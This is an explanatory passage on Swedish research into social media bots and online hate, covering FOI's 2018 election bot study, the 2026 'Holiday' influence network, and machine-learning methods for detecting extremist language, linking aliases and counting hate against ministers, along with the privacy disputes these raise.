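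Hedman and colleagues focused mainly on links. Of the 18,584 they classified, 52% led to professional news and 22% to "junk news", meaning sites that met at least three of five criteria such as false information, strong bias and imitation of real newspapers. Three Swedish sites, Samhällsnytt, Nyheter Idag and Fria Tider, received 86% of the junk news links. The abstract overstates the junk news share as one in three links, when 22% is closer to one in five. The 22% share was still the largest in any European election the project had studied.

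Only 36 links, or 0.2%, led to known Russian sources. This is evidence against large-scale sharing of Russian state media, but a foreign operation could also spread links to Swedish sites, which the method would count as Swedish.

*Even in Sweden?* (Schroeder, 2020) places the bots in the context of the Swedish media system and describes how both bots and anti-immigrant news sites promoted the Sweden Democrats' agenda. The article is not an independent check on FOI's count, because Ralph Schroeder had co-written an earlier paper on the election bots with Fernquist and Lisa Kaati, and because it also relies on separating bots from genuine accounts computationally.

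### The Holiday network

On 31 August 2026, eight years after FOI's study, the Psychological Defence Agency (MPF) reported on a bot network for which it did have evidence about the actor, and gave it the working name "Holiday". About 1,200 accounts on X, partly run by AI, had made more than 50,000 posts, comments and shares aimed at Sweden and several other countries in 2025 and 2026 (MPF, 2026).

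In the first phase, in spring 2025, the accounts argued on both sides of the same issues. Each account consistently supported or opposed the government and took an interest in a subject such as immigration, the economy or the climate. They also wrote about football and longing for the holidays, probably to seem human. The Swedish accounts were all more than ten years old, but that spring they had changed their usernames and deleted traces of earlier activity. They also used false location data that placed them in Sweden.

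The network went quiet in late 2025. When it returned a few months later, it was larger, active around the clock and more skilled with language, including sarcasm and humour. It now followed topics trending among Swedish users, replied to real accounts and joined in attacks on politicians, agencies, companies and media organisations. Its posts received more views and likes than before, and real users answered them. MPF calls the effect polarising, but its evidence covers the tone of posts and the reactions to them, not changes in opinions.

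Staff at Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, discovered the first accounts after MPF led an exercise in recognising information influence. MPF then traced the wider network and alerted X together with the Post and Telecom Authority, which coordinates supervision of online platforms in Sweden under EU law. X found that the accounts had broken its rules on coordinated inauthentic behaviour and closed all of them in summer 2026. MPF credits the Riksbank and the telecom authority when describing the discovery and removal, and mentions no role for FOI.

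MPF is confident that a state ordered the network, and sees clear signs that a company in East Asia built it. It names neither the state nor the company, and acknowledges that there has been no definitive technical attribution. The trade in such networks makes attribution harder, because an account's history may identify the supplier but not the buyer. Some of the accounts had earlier served in campaigns aimed at the United States, China and Taiwan, under other names and in other languages, probably for different customers of the same company.

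FOI's 2018 method would probably have had difficulty detecting the Holiday network. Its accounts averaged only about 42 posts each over more than a year, so few can have stood out by volume. A tally of party support might also have missed the operation, because posts for and against the government would partly cancel out. Similar pictures, creation dates and behaviour made the accounts identifiable as a group. Methods that compare accounts with each other, like the one that outperformed FOI's classifier in the 2018 comparison, suit this kind of network better than classifying accounts one at a time, although AI can also vary what each account writes.

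### The 2026 election

Before the election of 13 September 2026, the Psychological Defence Agency assessed that Russia was the main threat but that Swedish elections were not a priority target for it. Influence aimed directly at Sweden over the past year had been much lower than in 2022 and 2023, when the country faced two major campaigns. One reason was the broad Swedish consensus on support for Ukraine, which gave Russia less to gain from trying to sway the vote.

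The day after the election, MPF and the National Cyber Security Centre announced that there had been no major cyberattacks or foreign influence attempts. MPF's head of operations, Karin Lönnheden, said the agency had seen no extensive coordinated activity "from actors that we follow" in connection with the election, according to Digi.no's *Ingen store angrep mot valget i Sverige* (2026). This does not rule out smaller efforts or activity by actors MPF does not follow, and the statement came too early to cover what happened after the count.

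Claims of election fraud then spread on social media. The security expert Hanna Linderstål told Swedish Radio that their long-term effect could amount to cognitive warfare, which means manipulating how people think about the whole political system (Gustafsson 2026, *Experten*). It was hard to know who was behind the accounts, partly because of AI. The report gives no evidence of a foreign sender. Several criminal investigations into suspected fraud were under way at the time, so many users may just have been reacting to the news.

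Similarly, FOI's researchers found the word "valfusk" (election fraud) almost 2,500 times in their data on the day after the 2018 election. The discussion died down within days. The researchers suggested that some users were disappointed and that others had expected the parties most popular on Twitter to do better.

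## Machine-learning analysis of extremism and digital hate

Lisa Kaati, whose group at FOI carried out the 2018 bot study, has worked mainly on extremism, threats and hate online. She received a doctorate in computer science from Uppsala University in 2008 and spent more than a decade at FOI. She is now a senior lecturer and associate professor at Stockholm University, according to her staff page. Her research group there uses methods including large language models, and studies privacy, explainability and how to adapt models to new subjects.

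Kaati's co-authors include Katie Cohen, Amendra Shrestha, Magnus Sahlgren, the Uppsala psychologist Nazar Akrami and Fredrik Johansson, who also tested FOI's face and text detectors. Not everything they wrote together is FOI's work. Johansson, Kaati and Sahlgren wrote the 2016 book chapter *Detecting Linguistic Markers of Violent Extremism in Online Environments*, but only Johansson gave FOI as his affiliation. Kaati gave Uppsala University and Sahlgren gave the company Gavagai. In 2018, Kaati and Sahlgren both gave FOI.

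### The government assignments

In 2016, the government assigned FOI to map and analyse violent extremist propaganda, in a project due to run until March 2019. The first report, *Hatbudskap och våldsbejakande extremism i digitala miljöer* (2017), includes a study of texts by violent lone offenders. Its English summary, *Hate Messages and Violent Extremism in Digital Environments*, explains that FOI used computers because they can find patterns in large amounts of data that people would struggle to see. FOI also produced *The Digital Caliphate*, on Islamic State propaganda, under the same assignment.

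In 2020, FOI had 1.5 million kronor to continue its work, with a special focus on right-wing extremist and racist content, according to the Living History Forum, a government agency (Forum för levande historia, 2022). It was also to develop its analysis tools, map threats and hate against individuals and groups, and share its findings with the police and others. A further 500,000 kronor paid for a report on antisemitism in digital environments.

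The file numbers of both assignments begin with "Ku", for the Ministry of Culture, and neither assignment was limited to foreign actors.

### Linguistic markers of violent intent

Police cannot infiltrate or wiretap a group to find an attacker who acts alone, as Anders Behring Breivik did when he killed 77 people in Norway on 22 July 2011. In *Detecting Linguistic Markers for Radical Violence in Social Media*, Cohen, Johansson and colleagues (2014) therefore proposed searching extremist web forums for "weak signals" that a future attacker might leave. They concentrated on linguistic markers, which are text features that a program can detect and that correspond to known warning behaviours.

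Threat assessors look for several warning behaviours. Leakage means telling someone else about a plan to do harm, and a program can look for it in sentences that combine an expression of intent ("I will") with a violent verb. Fixation is a growing preoccupation with a person or cause, and one name or topic may come to dominate an author's posts. Identification means seeing oneself as a warrior or as the heir of earlier attackers. Brenton Tarrant, who killed 51 people in Christchurch in 2019, praised Breivik in his manifesto and wrote the names of earlier attackers on his weapons.

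Researchers usually test markers by comparing texts by violent offenders with texts by a non-violent control group, according to *The Grievance Dictionary* (van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues, 2020), which cites a 2016 study by Kaati, Shrestha and Cohen as an example. The choice of control group strongly affects what a classifier learns. If the offenders' texts are manifestos and the controls are ordinary blog posts, a classifier can separate them by recognising manifestos, and it would then flag peaceful people who write long political tracts.

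Few people commit such attacks, and fewer leave enough text to study. Even if a program correctly flagged all of 20 offenders, its true recall could be as low as 86% (at 95% confidence), so it might miss one attacker in seven. This estimate also assumes that the 20 cases are independent, which is doubtful when attackers copy each other's language. False alarms are a bigger problem than they were in the bot study, because attackers are far rarer than bots.

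The method is easiest to defend as a filter rather than as a predictor. A program that picks out 50 posts from a million for an analyst to read can be useful even if 49 of them are harmless. But a test of that use should measure how much time the program saves and what it misses, and comparing known attackers with bloggers measures neither.

### Linking several aliases to one author

An analyst who finds a threatening account may want to know whether the same person has others. Johansson, Kaati and Shrestha (2013), in *Detecting multiple aliases in social media*, compared accounts by writing style and by the hours when they posted. Style includes habits that depend little on the topic, such as how often someone uses particular smileys. In a 2015 follow-up, they added the day of the week, the month and other measures of time, and called the result a "timeprint".

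The program turns each account into a list of proportions and measures how similar two lists are by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

For example, suppose account A posts 60% of its messages in the evening, 30% at midday and 10% at night. Account B has 50%, 40% and 10%, and account C has 10%, 20% and 70%. The similarity is 0.98 between A and B but only 0.38 between A and C, so B is more likely than C to belong to the same person as A.

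Real examples of people with several aliases are hard to obtain, so the researchers created artificial ones. They took the most active users of the Irish forum boards.ie in 2007, split each user's posts at random into two accounts, and used the program to search for the matching account. The table shows how often the program's top match was correct.

| Number of users | Posting times | Writing style | Both |
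|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 89.6% | 71.4% | 93.0% |
| 4,000 | 70.6% | 44.6% | 75.4% |

Posting times worked better than writing style and required no text, so they could help with accounts that post only illegal images. However, the method needs many posts. In a related test, two classifiers used only posting times to pick an author from 200 candidates. The better one was right less than 20% of the time with 100 posts per author, and more than 80% of the time with 500.

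The random split makes the task easier than it would be in practice. If a user was on holiday in July, both halves of their posts will show the same gap. Someone who drops one alias in spring and starts another in autumn leaves no shared gap to match, and the researchers expected accuracy to fall in such cases.

Every artificial account also had a match. On a real forum, most people probably have only one account, so the program must be able to conclude that there is no match. The percentages in the table do not show how often it would wrongly link two strangers, which is the error that matters most to a person under investigation. Since then, language models have made writing style easier to disguise, because anyone can have a model rewrite their posts. Posting times are less likely to change by accident, but software can disguise them by delaying posts at random.

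### Counting hate against Swedish ministers

In *Monitoring Targeted Hate in Online Environments*, Isbister, Sahlgren and colleagues (2018) measured hate against government ministers in the comment sections of five immigration-critical websites before the 2018 election. They defined hate as a combination of a thought, such as seeing others as a threat or as worth less, and an emotion, such as contempt, disgust, fear or anger. In practice, they counted anything from swearwords to death threats.

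The material consisted of about 3 million comments from September 2014 to autumn 2017. The site Avpixlat supplied 97% of them, so the results provide little information about the other four, which included Nordfront, the site of the neo-Nazi Nordic Resistance Movement.

Psychologists and computer scientists read many posts and listed words in six categories: swearwords, anger, "naughtiness" (for example "clown"), general threats, death threats and sexism. They then expanded the lists using a word embedding, a model that gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that tend to surround it, so words used in similar ways get similar numbers. For each listed word, the experts looked at the 15 words with the most similar numbers and decided which to add.

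The program searched for each minister's full name and, to limit false alarms, checked only the words immediately before and after it. It found 23,184 mentions, almost half of them of the prime minister, Stefan Löfven. Few of the mentions had a listed word next to them. Mikael Damberg, the enterprise minister, had the highest share, but that was only two of his 169 mentions.

To avoid reading too much into such small numbers, Isbister and colleagues compared the count for each minister with an expected count:

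$$\text{expected count}=\frac{\text{uses of the category's words}}{\text{all words}}\times\text{mentions of the minister}$$

Words for naughtiness made up 0.076% of all words, so the 3,142 mentions of the justice minister, Morgan Johansson, should have produced about two such words. The paper's text gives the actual number as 14, but its table of deviations implies about five. For anger, the text gives eight and the table implies about six.

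The formula also makes the expected counts roughly half what they should be, because it allows for one neighbouring word per mention when the program checked two. Correcting this removes most of the apparent excess. The clearest exception is Löfven, who had about 24 words for naughtiness next to his name when chance would give about 16.

The program found no death threats or sexism, but this is weak evidence that there were none, as the researchers acknowledged, because the program missed every comment that used a pronoun, a first name or a nickname. Commenters often called Löfven "svetsarn" (the welder) or "Röfven", a play on a Swedish word for "arse". A phrase such as "borde dödas" (should be killed) would also rarely fit into a one-word window. Isbister and colleagues did not have people label a sample of comments, so the study has no figures for precision or recall.

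The researchers described the errors. Some comments denied the insult ("I don't think Stefan Löfven is stupid"), while others quoted Löfven or described him as the one making threats or getting upset. The researchers valued word lists mainly because a police officer with no technical training can see why the program counted a comment.

### One sentence and two methods

In the invented comment "Den som kallar Anna Ek idiot har inte läst hennes förslag" ("Anyone who calls Anna Ek an idiot hasn't read her proposal"), the writer is defending Ek, a fictional politician. The program would still count an expression of hate against her, because "idiot" is on the 2018 list for anger and comes straight after her name.

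A classifier trained on whole comments can use the context around a word. In newer language models, the numbers for "idiot" depend on the rest of the sentence, whereas the 2018 embedding gave the word the same numbers everywhere. If the training examples include enough comments that report or reject an insult, the classifier can learn that this comment defends Ek. Removing "inte" (not) leaves the word-list score unchanged, but the classifier can learn that it reverses the meaning, since the writer would then be claiming that people call Ek an idiot because they have read her proposal.

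But neither method can classify "Anna Ek har verkligen överträffat sig själv" ("Anna Ek has really outdone herself") from the words alone, because the comment is praise under an article about a successful reform and mockery under one about a scandal. A classifier also needs the article and the earlier comments, and perhaps knowledge of a joke that started on another site.

Training such a classifier for Swedish takes many labelled examples. *Detecting hate in digital environments*, a summary from Sweden's innovation agency Vinnova, describes a project that built a first model and a website, "hatomaten", where anyone could submit hateful texts to improve it. The Police Authority ran initial tests, but the project team concluded that the model needed more testing and more labelled data to perform satisfactorily. Hateful submissions alone are also not enough, because a classifier needs many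 harmless comments containing rude words to learn the difference.

The large language models of 2026 have made part of this work unnecessary. They handle negation, quotation and grammatical roles well in Swedish, and can read a whole thread together with a written definition of hate. An agency can therefore change the definition without relabelling thousands of comments. It still needs a labelled Swedish sample to measure the model's errors, and it loses some of the transparency that Isbister and colleagues wanted, because a model's explanation of a decision may not reflect how the model reached it. Researchers have also begun to apply machine learning to other texts. A 2025 project classified police descriptions of events to find possible hate crimes.

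### From online material to violence

*Onlineradikalisering* (Törnberg, 2025), a research review for the Segerstedt Institute at the University of Gothenburg, found a clear association between digital environments and radicalisation, especially among people who actively seek out extremist content and interact with it. But contact with such material does not in itself radicalise anyone. Törnberg describes the internet as a catalyst that can strengthen and speed up a process already under way.

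Some of the studies in the review link online activity to crimes. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz connected about 10% of hate crimes in some German regions to activity on the Facebook pages of the party Alternative for Germany. In Sweden, arson attacks on housing for asylum seekers increased after a wave of hateful rhetoric on social media in 2015 and 2016. Törnberg calls the associations almost causal. This seems too strong for the Swedish case, since the large number of asylum seekers arriving in those years could have driven both the rhetoric and the arson.

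Törnberg also cautions that if the internet itself drove political violence, attacks should have increased as more people went online. Instead, terrorism in the West rose in the 1970s, peaked in the 1980s and declined in the 1990s. It rose again after 2001 to another peak around 2010, and fell after 2014.

Törnberg discusses "stochastic terrorism", the idea that widespread hateful rhetoric makes it likely that someone will attack, although no one can know who, where or when. If this is right, monitoring the number of hateful posts could help to warn of a dangerous period, such as the months when asylum housing burned, but would not identify the person who will attack. Törnberg therefore advises practitioners to ask what extremist material means to the individual, and to watch for gradual changes in language and world view.

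### Disputes over definitions, evasion and privacy

Hate has no fixed definition that a program can learn. Forselius and Westerberg (2019) note in *Hate Crime 2018*, a report from the National Council for Crime Prevention, that the meaning of "hate crime" in Sweden varied over time and between agencies until 2015. That year, the council, the police and the prosecutors agreed on three legal provisions, including agitation against a population group and unlawful discrimination. FOI's count of hate against ministers was much broader and included insults that are not hate crimes, such as calling a minister a clown. Isbister and colleagues cite German research in which people labelling hate speech agreed very little with each other. Clear instructions and several labellers per comment can reduce the disagreement.

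People also adapt to being watched. According to Törnberg, many extremists moved to Gab and Telegram after the large platforms tightened their rules from 2016, and those who stayed used more memes, code words and irony to get past the filters. A word embedding can help to some extent, since a new code word tends to appear in the same contexts as the word it replaces. An expert could find "Röfven" among the neighbours of "Löfven", for example. This works only after people have used the new word often enough for the model to learn it, and it does not work for images or for groups that analysts cannot enter.

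Objections about privacy and free speech are harder to resolve by improving the technology. Most rude comments about politicians are legal, and a more accurate program can collect them more efficiently. Alias matching can expose a violent extremist, but also someone who uses a second account to discuss an illness or their sexuality. Its developers thought it reasonable to compare a few suspects in a criminal investigation, but much more questionable to search whole platforms for matches. They were working with police, philosophers and legal scholars on which uses should be acceptable.

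Openness is one possible safeguard. A Finnish project that scanned election candidates' public messages for hate speech told all the parties beforehand and had officials check the messages the program flagged. In Sweden, several police districts have introduced "digital patrols", in which officers talk to people on social media. The patrols are at least visible to the people they meet, unlike a program that collects comments. CVE, the national centre against violent extremism, wrote in 2025 that the patrols' work has to balance transparency and privacy.

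The matter is more sensitive because FOI is a state agency. In *She studies everything that is bad about the internet*, an interview in the university staff magazine Universitetsläraren, Kaati said that some people had seen her as a representative of the government or the Armed Forces when she worked at FOI, although she considered her role there the same as it is now. She had sometimes been afraid to answer the phone, and someone had called her a "Jihad Jane" out to Islamise the Swedish Armed Forces.
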